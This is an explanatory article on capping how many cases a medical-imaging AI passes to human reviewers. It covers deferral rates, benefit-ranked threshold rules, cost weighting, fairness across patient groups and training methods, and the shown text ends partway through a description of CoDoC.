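# Limits on how many cases a clinical AI may pass to human reviewers

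## Passing cases to a human, and why the number is limited

An AI that interprets medical images can decide some cases itself and pass the rest to a clinician to decide. Researchers call this deferral. The aim is to give clinicians the cases where their judgement helps most. But clinicians' time is limited. A department that can read a hundred images a day cannot keep up with software that sends it two hundred, so designers often set an upper limit on the share of cases the AI may pass on.

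### A chest X-ray example

A hospital might use an AI to check chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, with either the AI or a radiologist issuing each report. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to set out the mathematics and splits the AI into two parts. The classifier, m, takes the image x and predicts whether it shows pneumonia. The rejector, r, takes the same image and outputs 0 or 1. If r(x) = 0, the classifier's answer is final. If r(x) = 1, the case goes to the radiologist, whose answer, h, is final.

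The name "rejector" is slightly misleading, since no patient or image is rejected. It comes from older work on classifiers that could decline to answer. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces that work to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. There, declining carried a fixed penalty, regardless of who handled the case afterwards. Learning to defer, which dates from 2018, also accounts for the human's mistakes.

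What matters for patients is how often the AI and the radiologist, taken together, get the diagnosis wrong. Mozannar and colleagues call this the system error:

P[ (1 − r(X)) · m(X) + r(X) · h(Z) ≠ Y ]

Here Y is the true diagnosis. For any one X-ray, either r or 1 − r is zero, so only one of the two answers counts, and the formula gives the probability that that answer is wrong. The radiologist's answer depends on Z and not on X because a radiologist may know things that the image does not show, such as the patient's history.

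In this kind of deferral, the radiologist decides the case alone, without seeing the AI's answer. Mozannar and colleagues justify this design by citing earlier studies, which found that people who see an AI's opinion rely on it too much when it is wrong.

The deferral rate is the fraction of all cases that the AI passes to a reviewer, here the radiologist. Coverage is the fraction that the AI decides itself. If the hospital takes 400 chest X-rays in a day and the AI passes 100 to the radiologist, the deferral rate is 25% and coverage is 75%.

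### The cap, and a word with two meanings

The cap is an upper limit on the deferral rate, and its usual symbol is β. Mozannar and colleagues write it as

P(r(X) = 1) ≤ β

The probability that the rejector defers a randomly drawn case to the human must be no more than β. They want this limit because the human may not have much time.

The paper calls this inequality a "coverage constraint" because limiting the human's share of the cases also sets a minimum for the AI's share. In the paper's plots, "coverage" means the AI's share, the fraction of cases where the classifier predicts. A cap of β = 0.2 on the human's share therefore means coverage of at least 0.8. A newcomer could easily read β = 0.2 as "20% coverage" and build a system that sends four fifths of its cases to the radiologist.

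The older meaning of coverage is the share of cases the AI keeps. It goes back to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010 on selective classification, where a model answers only some of its cases and researchers ask how accuracy changes with the fraction it answers. This meaning is still in use. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) includes an experiment on chest X-rays with radiologists who tire over the working week. In that paper, coverage falls when the expert is accurate and rises as the expert tires, so it must mean the AI's share.

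"Deferral rate" is also ambiguous. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for research on fraud detection, uses the term for the maximum fraction of each batch of cases that may go to humans, but it can also mean the fraction measured afterwards. A system with a cap of 20% may well defer only 12%.

Another practical problem is that β is a proportion, while radiologists can read only a limited number of cases in a day. Suppose the radiologists in the example have the capacity to read 100 of these X-rays properly in a day. On a day with 400 X-rays, that capacity corresponds to a cap of 25%. On a day with 600, a 25% cap lets through 150, which is 50 more than they can read properly. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore states human capacity as a whole number of cases for each expert in each period, such as a working day. The paper notes that balancing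 the workload over a month is not the same as balancing it daily.

### Three jobs that go by the name of triage

"Triage" is a more confusing term than "coverage" because people use it for three different jobs, and a cap applies to only some of them.

In the pneumonia example, the AI either decides a case alone or refers it to a human. Machine-learning researchers often call this triage. For example, one of the methods that Mozannar and colleagues tested against their own, Differentiable Triage, divides cases between a classifier and a human. The cap β directly limits how many cases the AI can refer, and no human reads the cases it keeps.

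In breast screening, an AI can do a different job, which is to decide whether one person or two will read a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Many European screening programmes use double reading, in which two people independently interpret the same mammogram. With AI scores, a programme can give low-scoring mammograms one reader and keep two for high-scoring ones. A human still reads every mammogram, so a cap on deferral does not apply, but the programme can limit the share that get a second reader. For 10,000 mammograms, double reading takes 20,000 readings. If 10% go to two readers and the rest to one, the total is 11,000. Trials have tested such arrangements, and some programmes could also let the AI clear the very lowest-scoring mammograms alone, as in the pneumonia example.

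The remaining job is to reorder the worklist, the queue of images waiting for a radiologist, by moving the ones that look urgent to the front. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, a survey of UK radiology departments, calls this triage and reports that 26% of departments were using AI to prioritise images. No cap applies here, because every image still needs a reader and sorting doesn't change the day's total. The College asks how far such tools reduce the backlog and how far they only change its order.

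A claim that "AI triage" cut a department's workload by some percentage means little unless we know which job the AI did. If it only reordered the list of cases, the saving cannot have come from fewer readings.

Screening has some vocabulary of its own. When two readers disagree about an examination, or when one of them flags it, many programmes send it to consensus, a discussion between reviewers that settles what to do. The outcome may be recall, which means calling the screened person back for further tests. (In machine learning, confusingly, "recall" is another name for sensitivity.)

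Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reading flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reading clears. Suppose 40 of the hospital's 400 X-rays show pneumonia. If the AI flags 36 of those 40 and clears 324 of the other 360, its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. It has also flagged 36 X-rays that don't show pneumonia, so half of its 72 flags are false alarms. When a disease is rare, even a fairly accurate system can create a lot of work for the people who review the cases it flags.

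An interval cancer is a cancer found after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. Some were visible on the earlier image but the readers missed them, and others grew between screens. A programme can't count them all until the interval ends, so a screening trial can report its reduction in workload well before its effect on interval cancers.

### How short of readers hospitals are

A cap matters much more when radiologists are scarce, as they are in the UK. The Royal College of Radiologists puts the 2025 shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts 40% by 2030 if current trends continue. The 2024 figure was 29%, but the College warns that refinements to its method over time make comparison difficult.

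Demand is growing faster than staff. In England the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, rose by 9% between the financial years 2023/24 and 2024/25. The UK's consultant workforce grew by 4.3% from 2024 to 2025. Over five years the gap is narrower, with complex scans growing by 5.9% a year and the consultant workforce by 3.9%. Over a million imaging studies in 2024/25 missed the 28-day reporting target.

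The 32% shortfall is not a neutral figure, because the College campaigns for more training posts and measures the shortfall against its own estimate of what safe and effective care requires. The late reports are harder to dispute. CT scans and X-rays draw on the same pool of reporting hours, although growth in CT does not translate directly into a backlog of X-rays. A plain chest X-ray can also take far less time to report than a complex CT scan. The census estimates that consultants spend 48% of their time reporting images, so the pool is smaller than the headcount suggests. Meetings with other specialists, teaching and advising colleagues take up much of the rest of their time.

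The shortage of radiologists in the United States is milder and more disputed. The federal National Center for Health Workforce Analysis' *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) counts 39,980 active radiologists in 2023, of whom 33,776 were caring for patients. According to the American College of Radiology, the government projects that the supply of radiologists will meet 90% of demand in 2038, slightly better than for physicians as a whole. A group at Yale found that the number of practising radiologists rose by 12% between 2010 and 2022. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that the population also grew, so the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5.

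Researchers disagree about whether American demand for radiologists is outrunning supply. A 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, with the Harvard economist David Cutler as first author, claimed that declining use of imaging had let the country meet its needs without more radiologists. In October 2026, the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute objected that the article relied heavily on data from 2003 to 2016, and that Medicare figures show substantial growth in CT and MRI since then (Gonzalez, 2026, *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*).

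The institute has ties to the American College of Radiology, so it has a stake in the answer. But a coauthor of the older study agreed with the institute, and waiting times are consistent with its account. Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026) describes another Neiman study, of 2.9 million Medicare examinations, which found that the time between an outpatient scan and its interpretation grew by 27% from 2023 to 2024. The case for rising demand looks stronger, though much of the evidence comes from one side.

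### Too many cases, or the wrong ones

The hospital in the earlier example has 400 X-rays a day and radiologists who can read 100. Suppose that the rejector, without any limit, would pass on 160. (These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem.) Then 60 of the X-rays passed on each day would go unread, and after five working days 300 patients would be waiting, unless the radiologists started to rush.

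The basic mathematics does not prevent this. The system error counts wrong answers but not the time a radiologist spends on deferred cases, so a developer who worries about missed pneumonias has reason to make the rejector cautious. On the real datasets that Mozannar and colleagues tested, which included chest X-rays, accuracy often peaked when the AI decided some cases and humans decided the others. But that peak need not match the number of cases a particular department has time for. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies language models backed by human experts, adds a penalty for each deferral that changes with the state of the system, because the experts' capacity is limited.

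With a cap of 25%, the AI passes on only 100 X-rays on a normal day, so the backlog stops growing. The AI now decides the other 60 itself, though if the rejector works well, a radiologist would be expected to read them better. A cap is binding when it forces the AI to keep cases like these. If the rejector had selected only 80 X-rays, the same cap would have changed nothing. If a radiologist would get 5% of the 60 wrong and the AI gets 20% wrong, the cap raises the expected number of errors among them from 3 a day to 12. The size of this increase depends a good deal on which 60 X-rays the AI keeps.

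## Which cases to pass on when the number is fixed

A hospital that can review 100 X-rays a day needs a rule for choosing the 100. Reviews do the most good where the radiologist would be much more accurate than the AI. Choosing the X-rays where the AI is least sure of its answer often works fairly well, but it ignores how accurate the radiologist would be. If an X-ray is almost as hard for the radiologist as for the AI, reviewing it takes time and is unlikely to prevent an error.

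### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 chest X-rays fall into four groups, with error rates invented for this example. Most are clear. Some show subtle signs that radiologists usually catch. Some are murky, because the image doesn't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. The rest are unfamiliar to the AI, perhaps because the patients have an implant that was rare in its training data, but radiologists can read them with little difficulty.

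| Kind of X-ray | Number | AI error | Radiologist error | Benefit of deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 1% | 2% | −1 point |
| Subtle | 200 | 10% | 4% | 6 points |
| Murky | 100 | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

The benefit of deferral is the AI's expected error rate minus the reviewer's. For an unfamiliar X-ray it is 20% minus 5%, or 15 percentage points, so deferring all 100 of them avoids 15 errors on average. For a clear X-ray the benefit is negative because the radiologist is slightly less accurate than the AI.

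Working alone, the AI makes 76 errors (6 + 20 + 30 + 20). With a cap of 10%, it can pass 100 X-rays to the radiologist. If it passes on the 100 murky ones, where it is least sure, the radiologist gets 28 wrong instead of the AI's 30, and 74 errors remain. If it passes on the 100 unfamiliar ones, the radiologist gets 5 wrong instead of the AI's 20, and 61 errors remain.

The best rule is to rank the cases by benefit and defer from the top until the cap is reached or the benefit falls to zero. The last column of the next table gives the value of one more review under this rule.

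| Cap | Errors if the AI defers where it is least sure | Errors if it ranks by benefit | Errors avoided by one more review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76 | 76 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 74 | 61 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 59 | 55 | 0.06 |
| 30% | 53 | 49 | 0.02 |
| 40% | 47 | 47 | 0 |

At 40% the two rankings agree, because both select every X-ray that isn't clear. The radiologist would do worse than the AI on the clear ones that remain, so raising the cap further would not reduce errors. Sending all 1,000 X-rays to the radiologist leaves 53 errors, 6 more than the best mix.

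### The value of one more review

The same rule follows from the formula for the system error. Write a(x) for the probability that the AI gets case x wrong, u(x) for the probability that the reviewer does, and g(x) = a(x) − u(x) for the benefit of deferral. As before, r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the reviewer and 0 if the AI keeps it. Averaging over all cases,

system error = E[a(X)] − E[r(X) · g(X)]

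The first term is the AI's error rate working alone, 7.6% in the example, and the rejector cannot change it. The task is to make the second term as large as possible while keeping the deferral rate, E[r(X)], at or below β. Every deferred case counts equally toward the cap. So if a rejector defers a murky X-ray and leaves an unfamiliar one to the AI, swapping them lowers the expected number of errors by 0.13 without changing the deferral rate.

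The standard way to handle a limit like this is to put a price on what it limits. The price is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and it can't be negative. Charging λ for each review gives the Lagrangian:

E[r(X) · g(X)] − λ · (E[r(X)] − β) = E[r(X) · (g(X) − λ)] + λβ

Each case contributes separately to the right-hand side. Deferring a case adds to the total if its benefit g(x) is greater than λ and subtracts from it if g(x) is smaller, so the best rejector defers a case when g(x) exceeds λ. If every case with a positive benefit fits under the cap, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ rises until the deferral rate falls to β.

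Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that such a threshold rule is optimal for any fixed classifier. Their paper also gives a formula for the threshold: it is the value of λ, zero or above, that minimises

λβ + E[max(g(X) − λ, 0)]

In the example with a 20% cap, this gives λ = 0.06. One more review would avoid 0.06 errors on average, so the hospital would need about 17 extra reviews to avoid one error. Beyond a cap of 30%, it would need 50.

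A hospital can estimate how many errors one more review would avoid from a system already in use, even though it usually sees only one decision per patient. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) compare cases just above the deferral threshold with cases just below it. If the two sets are alike except for who decides them, the difference in accuracy is the effect of the review. For example, if the diagnosis is right for 94% of patients just above the threshold and 88% just below, one more review avoids about 0.06 errors. The hospital needs confirmed diagnoses on both sides to use this method, and can learn little from it about patients far from the threshold.

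The threshold rule also has a small gap at the 20% cap, because all 200 subtle X-rays have a benefit of exactly 0.06 and there is room for only 100 of them. Deferring only cases strictly above the threshold would leave half the cap unused and result in 61 errors instead of 55. If identical cases must be treated identically, the lowest possible error count is 59, reached by skipping the subtle X-rays and deferring the murky ones instead.

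Choosing 100 of the subtle X-rays at random solves the problem. Without random choice, finding the best set can be very hard. Charusaie and Samadi (2024) show this in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* by relating it to the knapsack problem of packing items of different sizes into a limited space. An AI that gives finely graded scores will produce few exact ties, so this matters less in practice.

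### From the reject option to the reviewer's errors

The threshold rule descends from Chow's reject option. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow studied how a system's errors fall as it declines more cases. The system declines a case when its expected loss from answering exceeds c, the fixed penalty for declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2. The system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, "no" if it is below 20%, and declines in between.

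Chow also found an early version of the value of one more review. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold, so each further rejection removes less error than the one before. Chow left out the human's mistakes. If reviewers had the same error rate on every case, this would not affect the ranking, and deferring the cases where the AI is least sure would be the best policy, because subtracting a constant from every score does not change their order.

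Reviewers' error rates vary from case to case, and the reason the AI finds a case difficult may help predict them. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity from novelty. A case may be ambiguous because the input lacks the information needed to decide, and more training data won't fix that. A radiologist with the same image may do little better, unless the patient's history helps. A novel case is unlike the training data, so the AI may fail on a case that a radiologist finds easy. The murky and unfamiliar X-rays in the example are simplified versions of these two problems.

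Selective classification replaced Chow's penalty for passing on a case with a target, such as the share of cases the AI should decide (its coverage). A hospital can set that share, though it may struggle to express the penalty for a review in the same units as a misdiagnosis. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that fixing a penalty, the coverage or an acceptable error rate leads to the same kind of rule. The AI answers when its expected error is below a threshold, passes the case on when the error is above it, and may choose at random when the two are equal.

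These methods judge the AI only on the cases it keeps, which can mislead a hospital that also cares about the cases passed to reviewers. With a 10% cap, deferring the murky X-rays leaves the AI with 46 errors in 900 cases (5.1%), while deferring the unfamiliar ones leaves it with 56 (6.2%). But deferring the murky X-rays is worse for patients, because it results in 74 errors instead of 61 once the reviewers' errors are counted.

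In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) also took the human's errors into account when ranking cases. Given a fixed amount of human effort, they asked which cases to automate and how to divide the effort among the rest. They tested this on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors grade for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and the AI alone about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%.

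The AI was better than the doctors on average, but the doctors were less likely to err on about 5% of the photographs. To find such cases, the researchers trained two more neural networks. One predicted the AI's errors, and the other predicted whether doctors would disagree, as a stand-in for their errors. Ranking cases by the difference between the two predictions worked better than ranking them by the AI's uncertainty alone. Even the simpler ranking beat both the doctors and the AI working separately. A ranking based on the true error rates, which nobody would have in practice, did much better than either.

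Only part of the improvement to 3.5% came from choosing the right cases. When the AI took over some photographs, more doctors could grade each of the remaining ones. That differs from a cap under which each deferred case gets one reviewer.

Okati and colleagues' setting is closer to that simpler kind of cap. They tested their method on hate speech and images of galaxies, not on medical data. Among the caps they tried, 80% gave the lowest error for hate speech and 60% for galaxies. As in the X-ray example, the best result came from dividing the cases between people and the model, although here people could take most of them.

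### When a missed disease is worse than a false alarm

So far, every error has counted the same. A missed pneumonia is usually more serious than a false alarm, and the benefit calculation can reflect this by weighting each kind of error by its cost:

benefit = cost of a miss × (AI's miss probability − reviewer's) + cost of a false alarm × (AI's false-alarm probability − reviewer's)

The error rates here are probabilities for a particular case before anyone knows whether the patient has the disease. Suppose a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm. On subtle X-rays, the AI might have a 5% chance of a miss and a 5% chance of a false alarm, compared with 1% and 3% for the radiologist. The benefit of deferral is then 10 × 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.42. On unfamiliar X-rays, both might miss 1%, but the AI might raise false alarms on 19% and the radiologist on 4%, so the benefit is only 0.15. The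 AI should therefore pass on the subtle X-rays first, although it makes twice as many errors per case on the unfamiliar ones.

This idea predates learning to defer. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a model by Pietraszek that minimises the weighted cost of errors while keeping the rejection rate below a limit. *MOBA* (2019) points out that this model minimises the plain error rate when both costs are equal. *MOBA* also criticises such models for requiring someone to supply the costs. Doctors and patients may well disagree about how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss.

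A hospital may also think an AI's error is worse than a radiologist's, perhaps because it is harder to notice and correct. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by giving the AI's errors extra weight. In the X-ray example, if the AI's errors count double, the murky X-rays move ahead of the subtle ones. If they count more than 2.3 times as much, the murky X-rays move to the top. Deferring the cases where the AI is least sure therefore makes more sense for a hospital that particularly wants to avoid AI errors.

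Even a heavy weight may not rule out automation. In the eye-screening test, the better ranking picked out 44% of the photographs, and the AI made no errors on them. But the carefully labelled test set was small, and rare errors could turn up in a larger one.

### What the ranking takes for granted

The ranking is optimal only if the error rates are right. Nobody knows the true diagnosis or the radiologist's answer when a new X-ray arrives, so the system has to estimate both error rates from past cases. If it estimates the radiologist's error rate on murky X-rays at 10% when it is really 28%, the estimated benefit of passing those X-rays on rises to 20 points, and they fill a 10% cap. The hospital then ends up with 74 errors, the same number as if it had ignored the radiologist's abilities.

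Errors in estimating the benefit of deferral don't average out, because a case is more likely to rank near the top if the system has overestimated its benefit. The actual gain from deferral therefore tends to be smaller than predicted. Underestimating the AI's errors is dangerous because those cases never reach a reviewer. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns that systems may defer too little when the underlying model is unreliable, and advises developers to check for this when they set the deferral rate.

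The error rate used for the reviewer should also be that of the person who will read the X-ray, because a panel's averaged answer can be more accurate than a typical member's. Okati and colleagues show that replacing individual answers with an average biases the estimated error, at least for squared error. A hospital that tests its AI against the consensus of three radiologists but sends each deferred case to only one may therefore defer too many cases.

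The calculation also assumes that the radiologist's accuracy does not depend on the number or mix of cases the AI sends. This assumption would fail if reviewers became tired or read differently when every case was hard.

A cap on the number of cases counts every case equally, however long it takes to review. If unfamiliar X-rays take ten minutes each and subtle ones take two, the hospital should rank cases by benefit per minute. In 1,000 minutes, a radiologist could read all 100 unfamiliar X-rays and avoid 15 errors. In the same time, the radiologist could read all 200 subtle X-rays and 60 of the unfamiliar ones, and avoid 21 errors. A 10% cap would forbid the better plan because it involves 260 reviews, even though it takes no longer.

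### Patient groups under one cap

The benefit ranking ignores which patients the X-rays come from. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients belong to a minority group whose X-rays are often murky, perhaps because their clinic has older equipment. Of their X-rays, 100 are clear, 20 subtle, 75 murky and 5 unfamiliar. With a 10% cap, the ranking sends 5 of their X-rays (2.5%) to a radiologist, compared with 12% of everyone else's, even though the AI is less accurate for this group. Their final error rate is 13%, compared with 4% for everyone else.

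One response is to require the same deferral rate in both groups, which means replacing the single threshold with one for each group. The minority group's threshold falls to 6 points while the majority's stays at 15, and 15 of the minority's subtle X-rays now go to a radiologist. The total number of errors rises only from 61 to about 62, but the minority's error rate barely changes because the radiologist isn't much help with murky images.

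Mozannar and colleagues use a stricter constraint, requiring the whole system to have the same error rate in every demographic group. In this example, no allocation of the 100 reviews meets that constraint. Even if the minority got all of them, its error rate would be 11.5%, compared with 6.2% for the majority. The hospital would do more good by replacing the equipment or improving the AI.

Equal deferral rates are not obviously the right aim either. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested a single threshold, set to defer about 20% of cases overall, on a system that predicts how pupils will do on mathematics questions. The system deferred 15–18% of cases for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes the difference to the harder questions that older pupils face and does not consider it unfair. That seems reasonable for schoolwork, but a hospital should check whether cases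 are difficult for medical reasons or because the AI learned too little about some patients.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained a model to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on tubes and other devices in the image. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no device. These patients most need a correct diagnosis, since they may not have had one yet.

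Overall accuracy improved as the model declined more low-confidence cases, but accuracy for the worst-served group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. Across the five datasets in the study, the model made disproportionately many confident errors on the worst-served groups, and a system that defers only uncertain cases would not pass those errors to reviewers. A benefit ranking could catch them, but only if its error estimates didn't repeat the model's misplaced confidence. Training the model to be about equally accurate for every group greatly reduced the problem, although this required group labels in the training data.

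A system can be unfair even when its AI and its reviewers are each fair. Suppose the AI and the radiologist each have a 10% error rate in two groups of patients. In the first group they make different mistakes, so a good rejector (the part of the system that decides which cases to pass on) can avoid most of them. In the second they fail on the same X-rays, so passing cases on doesn't reduce errors. Charusaie and Samadi therefore choose the classifier and the rejector together.

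Their solution extends the penalty per review to other constraints. For each case, the system compares deferring with giving each of the available diagnoses. It scores each action by its probability of being correct, minus a penalty for its effect on each constraint. If the only constraint is a cap on deferrals, deferring carries a penalty of λ and the diagnoses carry none. A fairness constraint adds a penalty that depends on the patient's group. For some constraints, this penalty also depends on how likely the reviewer is to say "yes", because the reviewer's diagnoses count towards the system's record.

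In a test on predicting reoffending, this method came closer than two earlier methods to equal rates of positive predictions across racial groups. It did not necessarily improve accuracy when fairness was not a concern. A second test, on income data, used a simulated expert.

There is less evidence for medical imaging. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that an earlier fair deferral method, by Madras and colleagues, requires each patient's demographic group for each decision. A hospital may not record this or may not want an AI to use it, and the 2026 paper develops a method that works without it. The paper also found no medical-imaging benchmark that tests fairness, deferral and workload limits together.

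## Training a system to stay under the cap

In the worked example, all 1,000 X-rays were available for ranking before the first decision. In practice, they usually arrive one at a time. The simplest way to keep a system under a cap is to train the rejector without a limit and choose a threshold afterwards. Developers can also build the cap into the training, or collect a batch of cases and use a program to divide them among the reviewers.

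### Choosing the threshold afterwards

A rejector usually gives each case a score, with higher scores for cases that seem more worth deferring. To set a 10% cap, a developer runs the rejector on 1,000 validation cases (past cases not used in training), sorts them by score and puts the threshold just below the hundredth-highest. The system then defers every new case that scores above the threshold. This step uses only the scores, not diagnoses or reviewers' answers, so a hospital can easily repeat it on recent cases.

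But a threshold that picks out exactly 10% of the sample won't pick out exactly 10% of future cases. The standard error of the deferral rate is

√(β(1 − β) / n) = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

or about 0.95 percentage points. The long-run deferral rate will therefore usually fall between 8.1% and 11.9%, and about half the time it will be above the cap. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 points would take 14,400 validation cases. A hospital that cannot collect so many can aim lower. If the threshold defers 8.5% of the 1,000 validation cases, there is about a 95% chance that the long-run rate is within the cap, but on average the hospital leaves 15 reviews unused for every 1,000 patients.

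A larger sample doesn't help if the patients change. Suppose the rejector defers the unfamiliar X-rays, which make up 10% of the total. If a new heart clinic raises that share to 15%, the same threshold defers 15% of cases. On a day with 400 X-rays, radiologists get 60 instead of 40. The hospital can reset the threshold using recent cases, but only after the extra work has started to arrive.

Researchers who compare deferral methods often avoid these problems by sorting the test cases by score and setting the cutoff that gives the desired deferral rate. Mozannar and colleagues drew their curves of accuracy against coverage this way. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, object that a hospital would need the scores of all its cases before it could decide whether to defer the first one. That is a fair criticism of the curves, but not of a threshold chosen in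 advance on validation cases.

Another objection to both is that a system trained for one cap may do poorly if a hospital moves it to another just by changing the threshold. In *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained the same method twice on images of colon tissue, once for a coverage of 0.2 and once for 0.6. When they varied the threshold, the two versions produced quite different curves.

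### Building the cap into training

An AI that will decide 40% of cases can specialise, but one that will decide 90% has to be reasonably good at nearly everything. Training the classifier and rejector together, with the cap in place, lets a developer account for this difference.

Mozannar and colleagues show how to do this exactly for linear rules. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the image by a weight, adds up the results and predicts pneumonia if the total is positive. A linear rejector uses its own set of weights to decide whether to defer. For each training case i, let r_i be 1 if the rejector defers it and t_i be 1 if the classifier gets it wrong. With h and y again standing for the radiologist's answer and the true diagnosis, the number of errors is the sum of

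(1 − r_i) · t_i + r_i · 1[h_i ≠ y_i]

where 1[h_i ≠ y_i] is 1 if the radiologist was wrong and 0 otherwise.

The first term multiplies two unknowns, which makes the problem harder to solve. But r_i and t_i can only be 0 or 1, so the product always equals the larger of 0 and t_i − r_i. Replacing it with a new variable, φ_i, gives a problem with no products of unknowns:

minimise Σ (φ_i + r_i · 1[h_i ≠ y_i])

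subject to φ_i ≥ t_i − r_i, φ_i ≥ 0 and Σ r_i / n ≤ β

Further constraints tie r_i and t_i to the two sets of weights. Without them, the solver could pick the best cases to defer one by one, without producing a rule for new patients. The problem is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, others (such as the weights) can take any value, and every expression is linear. The cap is a single constraint. The solution satisfies it exactly on the training cases, but the deferral rate can still drift on new patients, as it does with a threshold.

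Solving the program can take a very long time. With 1,000 training cases, it has 2,000 unknowns that must each be 0 or 1. Mozannar and colleagues also proved that the problem is hard even without a cap. Even if some pair of linear rules makes no errors, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair that does even slightly better than guessing, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

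The proof uses a radiologist who always answers "no". The system's final answer is then "yes" only when the rejector does not pass the case to the radiologist and the classifier labels it "yes". Finding the two rules therefore means finding two linear boundaries that together enclose the "yes" cases, which other researchers had already shown to be hard. Without deferral there is only one boundary to find, and an efficient method can find it if a perfect boundary exists.

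This result applies to the worst case, and commercial software can solve moderately sized problems. In one test on 1,000 artificial training cases, the best possible error rate was 7.5%. The exact program reached 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method.

For larger datasets and neural networks, Mozannar and colleagues designed a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that training can reduce step by step in place of the error count. The network divides a total of 1 among the possible diagnoses and an extra option, "defer". If p_y is the share it gives to the true diagnosis and p_defer the share it gives to deferral, the loss is

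−2 log(p_y + 1[h = y] · p_defer)

Suppose a patient has pneumonia and the network assigns probabilities of 0.2 to pneumonia, 0.3 to no pneumonia and 0.5 to deferral. If the radiologist was right, the deferral probability is added to the probability of pneumonia, and the loss is −2 log 0.7, or about 0.7. If the radiologist was wrong, only the probability of pneumonia counts, and the loss is −2 log 0.2, or about 3.2. When the radiologist was right, the network can reduce its loss by either learning the diagnosis or deferring, so it doesn't need to learn cases that the radiologist handles well.

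This becomes a weakness under a tight cap. The loss does not contain β, so the developer has to impose the cap afterwards by moving the threshold. The AI must then handle some of the cases that its training emphasized least. Mozannar and colleagues offer a version of the loss that also rewards the classifier for getting deferred cases right, which should reduce this problem.

They tested that version on about 4,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, with real radiologists' answers. For airspace opacity (areas of lung that look white because something other than air fills them), the combined accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the best competing method and 89.9% for deferring the cases where the AI was least confident. For pneumothorax (collapsed lung), the combined accuracy was 97.6%, below the 97.8% that four competing methods achieved. Each test set had about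 800 images, so half a percentage point is about four images.

The accuracy-coverage curves are more useful to a hospital with a cap than these single figures, because each method reached its peak accuracy at a different coverage. The best method without a limit may not be the best under the hospital's cap. Mozannar and colleagues suggest first trying Raghu and colleagues' simpler method, which predicts the AI's and the human's errors separately and then compares the predictions.

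Another way to build in the cap is to add a penalty to the loss when the deferral rate misses its target. This can be unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues aimed for 20% coverage on a standard set of everyday images, a penalty weight of 1 made the system defer everything and a weight of 50 made it defer nothing. Searching between these weights did not help.

Zhang and colleagues, an overlapping group, got a penalty to work by making two changes. Their penalty applies only when coverage is too low, and its weight grows during training for as long as the shortfall lasts. It acts on the average probability the system assigns to using the AI alone, which can differ from the share of cases the AI decides. For example, if a system gave the AI a 51% probability on every case and always chose the most likely option, the average would be 51% but the AI would decide every case. A developer should therefore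 count the actual deferrals before relying on such a system.

### Keeping the AI and training only the deferral step

Hospitals usually buy a finished AI that they cannot retrain. The manufacturer may keep how the AI works private, and regulators may have approved only that version. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that leaves the AI unchanged and learns only when to defer. The work came mainly from Google and its AI company DeepMind, and *Nature Medicine* published a later version in 2023.

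CoDoC learns from the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. Once in use, it needs only the score. The AI flags everything above a set operating point and clears everything below it, so its answer is fixed at any given score. CoDoC estimates how often clinicians were right about patients with similar scores, both those with the disease and those without it.

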